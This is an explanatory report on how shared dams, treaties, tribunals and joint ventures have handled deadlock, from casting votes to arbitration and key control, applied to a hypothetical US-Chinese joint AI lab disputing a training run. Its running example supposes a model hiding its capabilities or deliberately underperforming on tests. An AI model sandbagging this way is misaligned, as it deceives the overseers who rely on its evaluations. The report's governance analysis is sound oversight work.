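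In earlier disputes, Itaipu's executives had adopted "extraordinary provisional procedures" to keep paying bills, as Brasil de Fato reports, but they had not done so this time. In February the board released money until the end of March, according to The Brazilian Report (2024). In April the Brazilian newspaper Valor reported that Itaipu had frozen its budget again, and quoted an email with instructions for officials not to issue documents that would incur expenses, even if the computer system let them, according to The Brazilian Report.

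Presidents Lula and Peña had met twice without settling the Itaipu dam tariff. In May, Brazil's energy minister met Peña and announced an "historic" agreement, which officials in Asunción played down, according to LatinFinance. In CNBC Africa's *Brazil heralds Itaipu dam tariff agreement, Paraguay says deal not yet done*, one negotiator said the talks were in "the 90th minute". Within days Peña announced a tariff of $19.28 for three years, according to LatinNews' *In brief* (2024).

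This was about 64% of the way from the old tariff to Paraguay's demand. Brazil's side of the company softened the increase by subsidising its own consumers, with $285 million set aside for 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Cheap-Power Hope Meets Paraguay’s Hard Line On Itaipu After 2026*. The settlement worked partly because negotiators can set a price between two demands and use a subsidy to compensate the loser. Members of a joint AI lab who disagree about whether to finish or stop a training run have no obvious halfway point.

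### Itaipu's next deadline

The three-year tariff runs out at the end of 2026. The two governments intend to agree on a new one by 31 December and to negotiate Annex C, the part of the treaty that governs Itaipu's finances, during 2027, according to Bogarín's *Alliana viajará a Brasil para definir con Lula la tarifa de Itaipú* (2026). On 4 December Lula and Paraguay's new president, Pedro Alliana, arranged for their negotiators to meet in Brasília on 16 December, 15 days before the tariff expires, according to La Nación's *Alliana y Lula acuerdan reunión en Brasilia para avanzar sobre tarifa* (2026).

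Annex C was due for review after 50 years, in August 2023. The talks have since stopped and restarted, with one suspension coming after Paraguay accused Brazil of spying on it. In June 2026 Peña, then still president, said the talks had no deadline, according to La Nación's *Negociación del Anexo C no tiene plazo de cierre* (2026). Even a deal between the presidents might fail. Pedro Ferreira, a former Itaipu councillor, warned in October that Brazil's newly elected Congress would not approve an Annex C signed with Lula, according to Bogarín (2026), in *Itaipú*.

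The old terms stay in force until the governments replace them. According to ANE, Brazil's national academy of engineering, the same happened at Yacyretá, a similar dam that Paraguay shares with Argentina, when the parties passed a 40-year review date without an agreement. In a two-member lab, a clause promising a "review" of training limits might likewise oblige the members to talk but leave those limits unchanged if they disagreed.

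### Casting votes

A casting vote is an extra vote, usually the chair's, that decides a tie. Under the 1973 treaty, an executive board with equal numbers of Brazilians and Paraguayans ran Itaipu, and its Director-General had a casting vote. The first Director-General was Brazilian, so Brazil could win a vote that divided the board by nationality. The governments dropped the casting vote in 1986. The amended statute of Itaipu (1986) created two Directors-General of equal rank, who must both sign for the company to take on an obligation. These changes gave Paraguay equality but left the board with no way to break a tie.

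Whoever appoints a chair with a casting vote controls the lab whenever A and C disagree. If A appoints the chair permanently, C's vote makes no practical difference. If A and C must appoint the chair together, they can deadlock over the appointment, so the charter needs a default for that too. If the default is to leave the seat empty, tied votes go unresolved again. If the default is to keep the old chair in office, the state that prefers that chair has a reason to reject every successor.

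Rotation avoids these problems because each state appoints the chair in turn. The chair of Itaipu's council alternates between the two countries, but the statute gives the chair no casting vote. If it did, the result of a tied vote would depend on whose turn it was. Suppose the casting vote in a two-member lab alternates every 30 days, starting with A, and C stops the run at the end of day 45.

| Days | Who has the casting vote | What happens to the 90-day run |
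|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | A | It trains for 30 days |
| 31–60 | C | It trains for 15 days, then stops |
| 61–90 | A | It trains for 30 more days |
| 91–120 | C | It stops again |
| 121–135 | A | It trains for the last 15 days and finishes |

The run finishes 45 days late. At $31 million a day, the idle time could cost up to $1.4 billion, and C would still not have stopped the model from being finished, because C can pause the run only during its own turns and A needs to complete it only once. C could respond by using its turn to order the checkpoint destroyed, which would be as irreversible as finishing the model. A charter with a rotating casting vote should therefore not let the chair use that vote on decisions the next chair cannot reverse, but those decisions are the most likely to cause a deadlock.

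Rotation also rewards delay. On day 25, C knows that it will have the casting vote in six days. It can ask for more tests, or keep its delegates away if the lab has a quorum rule like Itaipu's. Delay is worthwhile if

gain from deciding the matter itself > cost of waiting per day × days until its turn

If C would gain 40 points by winning and loses 2 points for each day of waiting, it should stall whenever its turn is less than 20 days away. With a 30-day rotation, C should stall for most of A's turn. With a yearly rotation, C should stall only in the last three weeks of A's turn, but it would lose every dispute in the preceding eleven months. A has an incentive to force through as much as possible before its turn ends.

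### Neutral members

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal uses judges from other countries to break ties. Iran and the United States created it in 1981, in the agreement that ended the hostage crisis, to decide claims for money and property. Each country appoints three of the nine judges, and those six are supposed to choose the remaining three from other countries. Most cases went to panels of three, with one judge appointed by each country and a chair from a third country.

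The two sides often disagreed over who should fill the neutral seats, but neither side could keep a seat empty by disagreeing. If the six judges cannot agree, an outside "appointing authority" chooses, and if the governments cannot agree on that authority, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague names one. In the 1980s the appointing authority was the head of the Dutch Supreme Court, who appointed several neutral judges. The tribunal has disposed of almost 4,000 claims, even though the two governments have had no diplomatic relations since it was created.

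A neutral chair could not decide a case alone, because an award needed two of the three votes. American judges sometimes joined awards they thought were too low, explaining that there would otherwise be no majority. Needing a majority pushes judges to compromise when they disagree about a sum. But on day 45 the lab would have to choose between two options, and if A and C were opposed, the neutral would choose one.

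That one person would need to judge whether a half-trained model was hiding its capabilities. Few people have the experience to do this, and many of them have worked for American or Chinese labs. The neutral could rely on the lab's researchers instead, but A's and C's researchers might interpret the test differently. Giving the neutral their own small technical staff, with full access to the model from day 1, would help more than bringing in a distinguished judge on day 46.

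It is harder to find a neutral member whom both sides will trust. Iran accused one of the tribunal's neutral judges, Nils Mangård of Sweden, of bias and tried to have him removed. In 1984 two Iranian judges physically attacked him, which disrupted the tribunal's work until Iran replaced them. A neutral member of a US–Chinese lab would face subtler pressure. Their home country might depend on American chips or Chinese trade, and they might favour each side in turn in the hope of being reappointed. A long, non-renewable term would reduce the problem of reappointment but not that of the home country's dependence.

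Both states would also have to obey the neutral's ruling. The tribunal could pay successful American claimants from an account that initially held $1 billion of Iran's money, so they did not have to wait for Iran to consent to each payment. A lab's neutral would need similar control over the machines, such as a key needed to continue training.

A and C have to appoint the neutral before a dispute arises. If they copied the method in the Boundary Waters Treaty and started on day 45, the two countries that choose the umpire could take two months, and the run would have finished by then. A and C could instead approve a list of candidates before the first run and draw the neutral and two substitutes from it by lot. They might fail to agree on a list, but at that point no training would have started and neither would have spent $1.4 billion.

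## Can escalation, mediation or arbitration settle the dispute in time?

Members can refer a dispute to more senior officials, a mediator, an expert or a tribunal instead of giving a neutral outsider a vote. An escalation clause sets the order of these steps and, if carefully drafted, a time limit for each. On day 45 of the running example, the three states have 45 days left before the model is finished. Few of the procedures that governments have used would settle the dispute by then.

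### What each step adds

The table lists the usual steps. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in France. The Indus cases concern Indian dams on rivers that flow into Pakistan.

| Step | What it adds | How long it has taken, or may take |
|---|---|---|
| Working level | People who know the facts | Five fruitless meetings in five years on how to handle an Indus dispute |
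| Governing council | Authority to change the project's plans | More than four years for the OSCE's budget |
| Ministers | Money and concessions from outside the project | 18 months to choose ITER's site after ministers first failed to agree |
| Heads of government | Deals across unrelated subjects | About four months for Itaipu's tariff in 2024 |
| Mediator | Private talks with each side, and suggested terms | Up to 90 days under the ITER agreement |
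| Expert determination | A specialist's answer to a technical question | Nearly five years in the current Indus case |
| Arbitration | A binding legal ruling | About three years in an earlier Indus case |

These are mostly hard cases. Disputes that engineers settle over lunch leave no record, so the table exaggerates how long a typical disagreement lasts.

Officials at each higher level have more to offer but know less about the problem. Two presidents can trade a tariff cut for a vote on training, which would help if C's real complaint is about steel, but they can't tell whether a half-trained model is hiding its capabilities. Negotiators who expect the dispute to reach the presidents may also hold back their concessions until then, which wastes the time spent at the lower levels.

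A mediator can help when both sides would accept a compromise but neither wants to propose it. For example, C might accept a ten-day pause but fear that A would treat the offer as an opening bid. C could tell a mediator in confidence instead. But a mediator cannot impose a solution, so a charter whose last step is mediation still needs a default outcome.

### Three agreements on shared technology

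Governments that share expensive technology have been reluctant to let outsiders judge their disputes. Under the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, the partners' space agencies consult first, according to the text in *Article 23 Consultations*, from Japan's space agency, JAXA. Any partner can then request talks between governments, and can have the United States invite all the partners to the talks. If talks fail, the partners involved may use "an agreed form of dispute resolution", such as arbitration, but no partner has to agree to one.

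The same article requires a partner to give notice before making a significant design change that may affect the others, who can then ask for talks. A lab could require similar notice of each training run and its planned safety tests. Before anyone had spent $1.4 billion, C could then ask what would happen after a bad result.

Article 25 of the ITER agreement (EUR-Lex) adds a mediator and a timetable. Either side can ask the chair of ITER's council to mediate. If the chair comes from a member involved in the dispute, a representative of an uninvolved member takes over. The meeting must begin within 30 days and end within another 60. The mediator then recommends a non-binding solution. Arbitration again requires a new agreement. The ITER Organization's *Settlement of disputes* describes the members as free to choose the form and procedure.

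ITER has seven members, so it can usually find one outside the dispute to mediate. In the running example, A, B and C are all parties to the dispute, so the lab would have no member left to mediate.

The Treaty of Almelo goes further by letting any state involved in a dispute demand binding arbitration, with no appeal, if neither the joint committee nor the governments can settle it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium together with gas centrifuges, which can also produce material for nuclear weapons. The text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971).

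If A and B oppose C, they jointly appoint one arbitrator and C appoints another. The two arbitrators then choose a chair. C would therefore have as much influence over the tribunal as A and B combined. If anyone misses an appointment deadline, the president of the European Court of Human Rights can fill the empty seats, so a state cannot escape arbitration by refusing to name an arbitrator.

| Agreement | Time limits | Can one member force binding arbitration? |
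|---|---|---|
| Space station (1998) | None in days or months | No |
| ITER (2006) | 30 days to start mediation, 60 more to finish | No |
| Almelo (1970) | Two months to appoint arbitrators, three for the chair, none for the ruling | Yes, unless another member objects on security grounds |

The security exception could defeat Almelo's arbitration clause. The treaty does not require a state to prove its security grounds and names nobody to judge them. In an AI lab, state A could object that arbitrators would need to see the model weights or secret test methods, and it might be right. Before the first run, the members could reduce this problem by choosing arbitrators with security clearances.

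Almelo's arbitrators can also rule only on what the treaty, or a decision made under it, means and requires. The joint committee must decide unanimously, but if its members fail to approve a research programme, nobody has broken a rule and the arbitrators have nothing to interpret. Arbitrators would face the same problem in the day-45 dispute unless the lab's charter set a standard for continuing.

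### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, agreed to a more complete set of steps for resolving disagreements in the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty. The treaty gives Pakistan most of the water in three western rivers and gives India three eastern ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if the designs stay within certain limits. According to the World Bank, which also signed the treaty, the two countries' joint commission handles "questions", a neutral expert resolves "differences", and a court of arbitration hears "disputes".

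Both upper steps, a neutral expert and a court, have worked in disputes between India and Pakistan. *The Indus Waters Treaty* (Sanan, 2025) describes how a neutral expert decided in 2007 how far the top of India's Baglihar dam could rise above the water. In 2013 a court gave each side something by letting India divert a tributary for its Kishenganga plant but requiring it to release at least nine cubic metres of water per second downstream. That court had started in 2010, according to India's Ministry of Water Resources.

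In August 2016 Pakistan requested another court, to rule on the designs of Kishenganga and a second plant, Ratle. Less than three weeks later, India requested a neutral expert for the same two plants. Sanan explains that Pakistan wanted principles that would also bind India's future plants, and interim orders, which the expert could not give. India insisted that technical disagreements go to the expert first. Each country refused to help appoint the court or expert the other had requested.

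The World Bank, which had to help with both appointments, paused them in December 2016 so that the two countries could find another solution, but they did not find one. The Government of India complained that Pakistan refused to discuss the impasse at five meetings of the commission between 2017 and 2022. Pakistan's objections to Kishenganga were still unresolved when India opened the plant in 2018. The pause therefore had the same effect as a "continue" default, since India could keep building.

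The World Bank (2022) announced that both the neutral expert and the court of arbitration processes would resume, although it still saw "practical and legal risks" in running them together. It appointed the expert, Michel Lino, on 13 October 2022, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*. The court followed in January 2023. It has five members instead of seven because India refused to name its two.

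The court and the expert each ruled that they could hear the case, and the expert found nothing in the treaty against parallel proceedings. India could therefore support the process it preferred, and it boycotted the court, which could then inspect only a plant on the Pakistani side. Sanan noted in April 2025 that only the expert had been able to visit the disputed plants in India. Arbitrators for a joint lab would have the same problem if A refused to let them test a model in its data centre.

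### India suspends the treaty

Gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its alleged support for cross-border terrorism, according to *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position* (Bishnu J, 2026).

The court kept working. In June 2025 it ruled that India's announcement did not limit its authority, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* (2025) reports. In August it interpreted the treaty's limits on new plants, including how much water they may store. Pakistan asked for a clarification, which came in November, and the court issued a further award on water storage in May 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders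 Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). (The Permanent Court of Arbitration is the secretariat. News reports often confuse it with the five arbitrators.)

On 31 August 2026 the arbitrators ruled unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan remained in force. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), they found that neither country could suspend the treaty alone and that India could not rely on "sovereignty" to escape it. They also found that even if Pakistan had sponsored terrorism, it would not have breached a treaty about water.

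They also ordered India not to pour concrete for Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the expert's decision, which they expect by July 2027. India replied that the court's rulings "will have no effect" on its projects, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). On 20 November an Indian spokesman said there was "absolutely no change" in India's position.

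Pakistan has won almost every legal point, but its protection now depends mostly on how long dams take to build. Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, reports that the suspension gives India more freedom to carry out works on the western rivers, but that large-scale storage or diversion remains years away. C would not have that much time, because A could finish the model in 45 days if it ignored a tribunal and kept its machines on.

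India may still return to arbitration. Sanan points out that it also objected to the International Court of Justice's authority in two earlier cases, but later took part in one and settled the other. Pakistan could then use the rulings in new talks. But if the members of a joint lab took several years to return to arbitration, there would be little left for them to arbitrate.

### What arbitrators cannot decide

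The Indus arbitrators could rule on dam designs because the treaty sets limits on them, but they could not settle the quarrel over terrorism that led India to suspend the treaty. In the running example, arbitrators could decide whether the researchers ran the day-45 test properly, whether A withheld the results, or whether the model failed by a standard in the charter. They would have no legal basis for deciding whether a finished model is worth a 1% risk of disaster.

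An arbitrator could settle more of the dispute if the members set a standard before training starts. For example, the charter might require a pause if the model deliberately underperforms in more than 2% of trials. An expert could check whether the model had passed that threshold. The three states would still have to agree on the 2%, but they would do so before they knew whom it would help. They could not set a standard for a danger nobody had foreseen.

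Under a vague standard, the states would continue their argument before the arbitrators. In its May 2026 award, the Indus court required India to base its water storage calculations on "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projections, which leaves plenty to dispute. But the court also presumed that a projection of electricity demand complies if the plant supplies power at peak times and in line with actual demand across the week. Otherwise, India must justify the projection with specific data. A charter could similarly presume that a run may continue if the model passes a fixed set of tests. If the model fails, the states that want to continue would have to justify doing so with evidence.

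The choice of a site for ITER shows how governments settle a question that has no legal answer. By late 2003 the candidates were Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. Technical reviews had found both suitable, and the six partners at the time split evenly. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while China and Russia supported the European Union. Ministers met in Washington in December 2003 and failed to agree.

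In June 2005 the ITER parties chose Cadarache, France, as the site for the fusion reactor, after Japan received concessions. Japan would pay about 10% of the construction cost but get about 20% of the industrial contracts and staff posts. The EU would support a Japanese candidate for Director-General and help pay for fusion research facilities in Japan. A tribunal could not have ordered this deal, because no rule entitled Japan to any of it.

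The method suits disputes over prestige and benefits. But if C thinks the model could cause a catastrophe, taking a package like Japan's would mean accepting that danger in return for jobs. The ITER partners were also able to wait 18 months because nobody had started building the reactor.

### A procedure fast enough for a training run

Most of these procedures would end after the model has finished training. If C invoked ITER's mediation clause on day 45, the meeting could end as late as day 135. Under Almelo's clause, the tribunal might not have a chair by then. The Indus expert's work, from appointment to the expected decision, will have taken 19 times as long as a 90-day training run.

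Interim orders preserve the situation until a tribunal can decide the main question. The Indus arbitrators asked whether Pakistan's claimed rights were plausible and whether waiting would harm those rights. Under its own schedule, India would finish most of the concrete before the expert ruled, and reinforced concrete is difficult and expensive to remove. A finished model would be even harder to undo, because members might already hold copies.

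Pakistan requested the interim order in March 2026 and got it at the end of August. At that speed, C would have its order around day 200. But courts can act much faster. In March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona. The court issued an order within about a day, but Arizona executed LaGrand a few hours later.

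A lab could combine a quick interim order with a standing panel, which the three states would appoint and staff before the first run. It might work like this:

1. On day 45, C files a complaint, and engineers pause the run at a checkpoint.
2. By day 47, the panel decides whether C has a plausible case. If not, the run resumes, after an idle period that costs about $62 million.
3. If C has a plausible case, the panel's staff repeat the test, and all three states comment on the results.
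4. By day 55, the panel rules on whether the model meets the charter's standard. The ten-day pause costs about $310 million.

Ten days may be too short for researchers to explain a strange result, but the panel would only have to decide whether the model had failed the standard. It could extend the pause once if the repeated test was inconclusive.

A state that wanted concessions could use such a panel to stop every run for two days. The charter could discourage this by making C pay the full cost of a pause if its complaint fails. If the members split the cost equally, C would pay about $103 million for ten idle days. Under a "loser pays" rule, it would risk paying $310 million. That might deter a state holding out for concessions, but it might also deter a poorer state with an honest fear. A milder rule could charge C only if the panel finds on day 47 that C has no plausible case.

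Each deadline also needs a rule for what happens if it is missed. The World Bank's pause lasted more than five years because no rule forced the appointments to go ahead. A lab's charter could name a substitute to fill an empty seat within a day or two, as the Treaty of Almelo does more slowly. The charter would also have to say what happens if the panel has not ruled by day 55. If the run then resumes, A has a reason to slow the panel down by submitting too many documents, and C has the same reason if the run stays paused.

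The panel might find that the model had passed, deliberately underperforming in 1.9% of trials against a limit of 2%. C could accept that finding and still think the run too dangerous to finish. The dispute would then return to the three governments, and if none of them changed its position, the charter's default would apply.

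## How have companies handled deadlock in cross-border joint ventures?

When talks, mediation and arbitration have all failed, a company can sell its share and leave, which a government may not be able to do. Lawyers therefore write some clauses into joint-venture contracts that try to settle a deadlock and others that separate the owners.

Three disputes between foreign companies and local partners tested such contracts. BP and a group of billionaires fought over the Russian oil company TNK-BP, the French food company Danone fought over the Chinese drinks maker Wahaha, and the British chip designer Arm lost control of its Chinese venture to the venture's own chief executive. All three are famous because they went badly, so they are useful for understanding how the clauses fail but not for estimating how often they do.

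### The usual clauses

A joint venture contract normally lists reserved matters, which are decisions that need a supermajority or every owner's consent. The law firm HFW notes that these lists can cause deadlock even when one owner has most of the shares, because they are meant to protect the smaller owner. Some contracts define deadlock precisely, for example as a failure to agree on a budget within a stated period, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Unlocking the Deadlock in Real Estate Joint Ventures*. The owners' chief executives then try to settle it, and if they fail, a compulsory buy-out or a "divorce" may follow.

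| Clause | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved matters | Gives each owner a veto over listed decisions | Every item on the list can deadlock |
| Escalation | Sends the dispute to the owners' chief executives | They may disagree too |
| Independent directors | Adds outsiders who can break a tie on the board | The owners must agree on the outsiders |
| Put and call options | A put lets an owner sell its share to the other, and a call lets it buy the other's | The owners may dispute the price |
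| Winding up | Ends the venture and sells or divides its assets | Someone has to get the intellectual property |

Chambers' *Joint Ventures 2025* (2025) also describes rotating chairs with a casting vote, and buy-sell clauses, under which one owner names a price and the other must buy or sell at it. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Joint ventures in the clean energy sector* explains that no single mechanism suits every venture, partly because the right choice depends on the owners' bargaining power.

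### TNK-BP's fight over the chief executive

BP invested about $8 billion in 2003 for half of TNK-BP, according to Rosneft (2013), the Russian state oil company that later bought the venture. The other half belonged to Alfa-Access-Renova (AAR), a consortium of billionaires. BP and AAR had equal numbers of seats on the main board. BP nominated the chief executive, and AAR appointed the chairman.

In 2008 AAR wanted to replace the chief executive, Robert Dudley, who had come from BP. It accused Dudley of favouring BP and of missing chances to expand abroad. BP disagreed, and neither side could outvote the other. The fight moved to courts and government offices:

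1. From March, 60 BP specialists could not work at TNK-BP. At first a Siberian court's injunction kept them out. After the court lifted it, TNK-BP's own security guards stopped them at the door, according to BP's account in The Moscow Times' *Court Bars BP Workers at TNK-BP*.
2. On 23 July the same court annulled the agreement under which BP supplied 148 foreign specialists. A small shareholder, a brokerage that former employees of AAR's Alfa Bank had started, brought the case. AAR denied any link to it.
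3. On 24 July Dudley left Russia after failing to renew a work visa, and promised to run the company from abroad, as The Moscow Times' *Harried Dudley Leaves the Country* (2008) reports.
4. In August a Moscow court barred Dudley from the post for two years for disobeying labour inspectors, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Bars Dudley From Post for 2 Years*.

BP accused its partners of arranging the official pressure, while Russian officials called the dispute an ordinary commercial disagreement. The pressure helped AAR get a result it could not get by voting, whoever was behind it.

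TNK-BP made $4.7 billion in the first half of 2008, more than double its profit a year earlier, while its owners argued about who should be in charge. The company in effect had a "continue" default, because its wells kept producing oil during the dispute.

### Independent directors, for nearly three years

The owners agreed to end their dispute in September 2008. Dudley would step down by the end of the year, and three independent directors would join the board, according to BP (2008). BP could still nominate the chief executive but promised to choose a Russian speaker with long business experience in Russia. Both sides called the agreement a victory, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *TNK-BP (B)*.

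The new board had four directors from BP, four from AAR and three independents, including the former German chancellor Gerhard Schröder. The independents were there "to avoid the risk of deadlock" (BP, 2009). If the owners disagreed, either side needed two of the three independents to reach a majority of six votes out of 11. But the final agreement still required a unanimous board for some decisions, including large acquisitions and contracts (BP, 2009).

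That exception became important after BP announced a $16 billion share swap with Rosneft in January 2011, along with a plan to explore the Arctic together. AAR objected that this broke the shareholder agreement, which restricted what either owner could do in Russia outside TNK-BP. Alexander Shokhin, one of the independent directors, said the board's vote on the deal would depend on the independents, according to The Moscow Times' *Schröder, Shokhin, Leng Set to Rule on BP-Rosneft* (2011).

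In March, TNK-BP's managers proposed that their company take BP's place in the deal. *TNK-BP Board Offers No Solution in Standoff* (Amos, 2011) quotes AAR's Mikhail Fridman as saying that every director except BP's nominees supported this. If everyone attended, the vote was seven to four, yet the proposal failed, presumably because a deal of this size needed unanimity. The independent directors could break ties on ordinary business, but not on the largest decision the company faced.

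The independent directors' resignations also caused deadlock. Schröder and another independent, James Leng, resigned in December 2011 because they did not want the burden of deciding between the owners, according to Interfax (2011). The charter allowed the board to take decisions only when all 11 seats were filled. By May 2012 a BP nominee had filled one of the empty seats, but the other was still vacant, so TNK-BP cancelled a board meeting and postponed its quarterly dividend, according to Neftegaz.ru's *TNK-BP May 25 Board Meeting Cancelled* (2012). Fridman, by then the chief executive, resigned within days.

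### A tribunal that stopped a deal

Arbitration worked better for AAR, at least in blocking BP's deal with Rosneft. According to BP (2011), the English High Court issued an order on 1 February 2011, on terms agreed by both sides, to set up a tribunal quickly. On 24 March the tribunal kept an interim injunction against the deal in force. AAR (2011) announced that the tribunal had found a breach of the shareholder agreement. BP (2011) described the ruling only as a continued injunction, but promised to respect it.

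The ruling came 51 days after the court order, which is very fast compared with the Indus cases. It would still come six days too late in the running example, where the run has 45 days left.

The order became final in practice because the deal had a deadline and lapsed on 16 May, as BP (2011) confirmed in a joint statement with AAR. BP also had good reasons to obey the order, since it was a listed company based in London and had announced the deal publicly before completing it.

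Blocking BP did not give AAR or TNK-BP the Arctic project. BP and Rosneft unsuccessfully offered AAR $32 billion for its half of TNK-BP, according to *BP's Arctic oil deal with Rosneft collapses* (International Business Times). *ExxonMobil succeeds BP to Russian Arctic deal* (Karadelis, 2011) reports that ExxonMobil took BP's place in August. Both owners of TNK-BP had lost the opportunity to a competitor.

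### Leaving for cash

The missing dividend in 2012 hurt both owners about equally, since each had received $3.75 billion from TNK-BP in 2011, according to The Moscow Times' *TNK-BP Head Quits as Shareholder Crisis Flares* (2012). A week after the cancelled board meeting, BP disclosed that it had received offers for its half. AAR responded that equal ownership had become "inoperable", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Talks start on sale of BP's TNK-BP stake* (2012). The offers may have mattered more than the dividend, though the timing fits the idea that a harsh default makes both sides settle if both fear it.

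The shareholder agreement gave AAR the right to 90 days of talks about buying BP's share, starting on 19 July, but BP could negotiate with other buyers at the same time (BP, 2012). This clause worked as intended, because it gave AAR a chance to buy without letting it trap BP in the company. In October both owners agreed to sell to Rosneft. They dropped their remaining claims against each other in November (BP, 2012), and the sales closed on 21 March 2013.

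BP received $16.65 billion in cash and 12.84% of Rosneft for its half of TNK-BP. It spent $4.87 billion of the cash on another 5.66% of Rosneft. At that price, the 12.84% stake was worth about $11 billion, so BP's half sold for about $27.7 billion in total. AAR sold its half for $27.73 billion in cash, according to Rosneft (2013). After five years of fighting, the two owners left with almost equal amounts, and BP's half was worth more than three times its original investment.

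### Danone's 51%

Danone had more formal power in China than BP had in Russia. Its venture with the Wahaha Group began in February 1996, with 49% held by Wahaha and 51% by a Singapore company owned by Danone and a Hong Kong investor. Danone gained majority control in 1998 by buying out the investor. Dickinson (2007), in *Danone v. Wahaha*, reports that this angered Wahaha's chairman, Zong Qinghou, who had thought of Wahaha as the largest of three owners. Danone counters in its *Fact Sheet* (2007) that foreign shareholders had 51% under the original agreement.

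Wahaha contributed its brand, which an appraiser valued at 100 million yuan, and the foreign side contributed 500 million yuan in cash. China's Trademark Office refused the brand's transfer because it belonged to a state-owned enterprise, so in 1999 the partners signed an exclusive licence instead. They registered only an abbreviated version of the licence because they feared another refusal.

Danone had a majority on the board but left daily management to Zong, who gave senior jobs to relatives and Wahaha staff. From 2000 Zong and the Wahaha Group set up companies outside the venture, which sold the same drinks under the same brand. The same sales staff sold both sets of products, and Zong decided how to divide the profits, according to Chinese press reports that Dickinson cites. Danone apparently learned of these companies only in 2005. It demanded a 51% stake in them, but Zong refused.

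Danone started arbitration in Stockholm in May 2007 and sued companies and relatives of Zong in California in June. It said the outside sales were costing it $25 million a month, according to ciplawyer.cn's *Wahaha gets latest laugh in trademark case ruling* (2008). Wahaha began its own arbitration in Hangzhou, its home city, and got a ruling within six months.

The Hangzhou arbitrators found that the agreement to transfer the trademark had ended and that Danone had complained too late, according to DairyReporter's *Court rules against Danone in Wahaha battle* (2007). Danone objected that the arbitrators had ignored evidence from the Trademark Office. In 2008 a Hangzhou court left the brand with Wahaha.

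Danone won some early orders abroad. In November 2007, courts in the British Virgin Islands and Samoa froze the assets of ten companies with alleged links to Wahaha, according to Just Food. But a judge lifted the British Virgin Islands injunction in December 2008, according to the Eastern Caribbean Supreme Court's *Danone Asia Pte Limited v Golden Dynasty Enterprise Limited* (2009). In February 2009, the Californian court dismissed Danone's case and ruled that the dispute belonged in China, according to Wahaha. The dispute involved at least 25 lawsuits and arbitrations in five countries, according to Shanghai Daily's *Danone, Wahaha split*.

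On 30 September 2009, Danone and Wahaha announced that Danone would sell its 51% stake to its Chinese partners. In a joint statement, the companies credited the support of the Chinese and French governments (Food Ingredients First, *Danone and Wahaha Group to End Joint Venture*, 2009). The reported price was €300 million ($438 million), less than a fifth of the $2.6 billion that Wahaha's lawyers said Danone had demanded earlier (Xiao, *Danone, Wahaha reach a settlement in beverage dispute*, 2009).

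The Stockholm arbitrators ruled for Danone on the day it decided to settle, according to China Briefing's *Swedish Arbitration Court Rules in Favor of Danone*. They found that Wahaha had broken its promise not to compete. Danone had requested arbitration more than two years earlier, and the settlement left the ruling without effect.

Zong's control of the managers and the sales network mattered more than Danone's legal rights. Even if Danone had quickly won the arbitration in Stockholm, it would still have needed the cooperation of people who worked for Zong. But the flawed trademark licence had also weakened Danone's case, so Zong's control was probably not the only reason Danone sold its stake at a low price.

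### Arm China and the company seal

Arm's Chinese venture was not deadlocked. Arm owned 49% and investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu held the rest, according to South China Morning Post's *UK chip firm Arm wrestles for control of Chinese joint venture*. In June 2020 the two sides agreed, by a vote of seven to one, to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, according to eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*. An investigation had found that Wu failed to disclose conflicts of interest, as TechNode (2022) reports.

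Wu refused to leave and kept the company seal, the stamp that authorises a Chinese company's official documents. Without it, the successors chosen by the board could not take over, and Wu remained in practical control for 22 months.

Arm (2022) reports that the board unanimously appointed two new chief executives in April 2022, and that the authorities in Shenzhen registered one of them as the company's legal representative. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* reports that Arm had gone to court to get new registration documents and a new seal. The local authorities recognised the new representative even though Wu still disputed his removal.

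### What carries over to governments

In an AI lab, the passwords and keys that start or stop a training run would be the equivalent of the seal. Suppose A, B and C all vote to stop on day 45, but the director refuses and alone holds the keys. If regaining control took as long as it did in the Arm China case, the members would get it back more than a year and a half after the model was finished. The lab would also have no outside authority like Shenzhen's to issue new keys. The members could avoid this problem by dividing the keys among several people and automatically cancelling a dismissed director's access.

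A host government can also weaken a partner without changing its voting rights. If the data centre is in A, A could refuse visas to C's safety researchers, much as Dudley and other foreign staff at TNK-BP had trouble getting theirs. C would still have its veto but could no longer check the test results it used to decide its vote. The charter could guarantee entry to each member's inspectors and pause training if the host kept them out for more than, say, two days. A would then lose time by excluding them, as long as the pause did not depend on A's engineers.

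Parallel projects may be the hardest problem to solve. Both TNK-BP and the Wahaha venture had rules against competing with the joint company, but only TNK-BP's rule stopped the competing project. BP announced its plan before carrying it out, and then obeyed the tribunal. Zong's companies were already making and selling drinks when Danone discovered them, about five years after they began.

Those drinks were on sale in shops, but if A secretly used the lab's training methods in a national project, C might not find out until A released a model, and might never find out if A kept the model for its own use. A promise not to compete would therefore need inspections of A's other data centres, and C would have to discover a violation before the rival training run finished.

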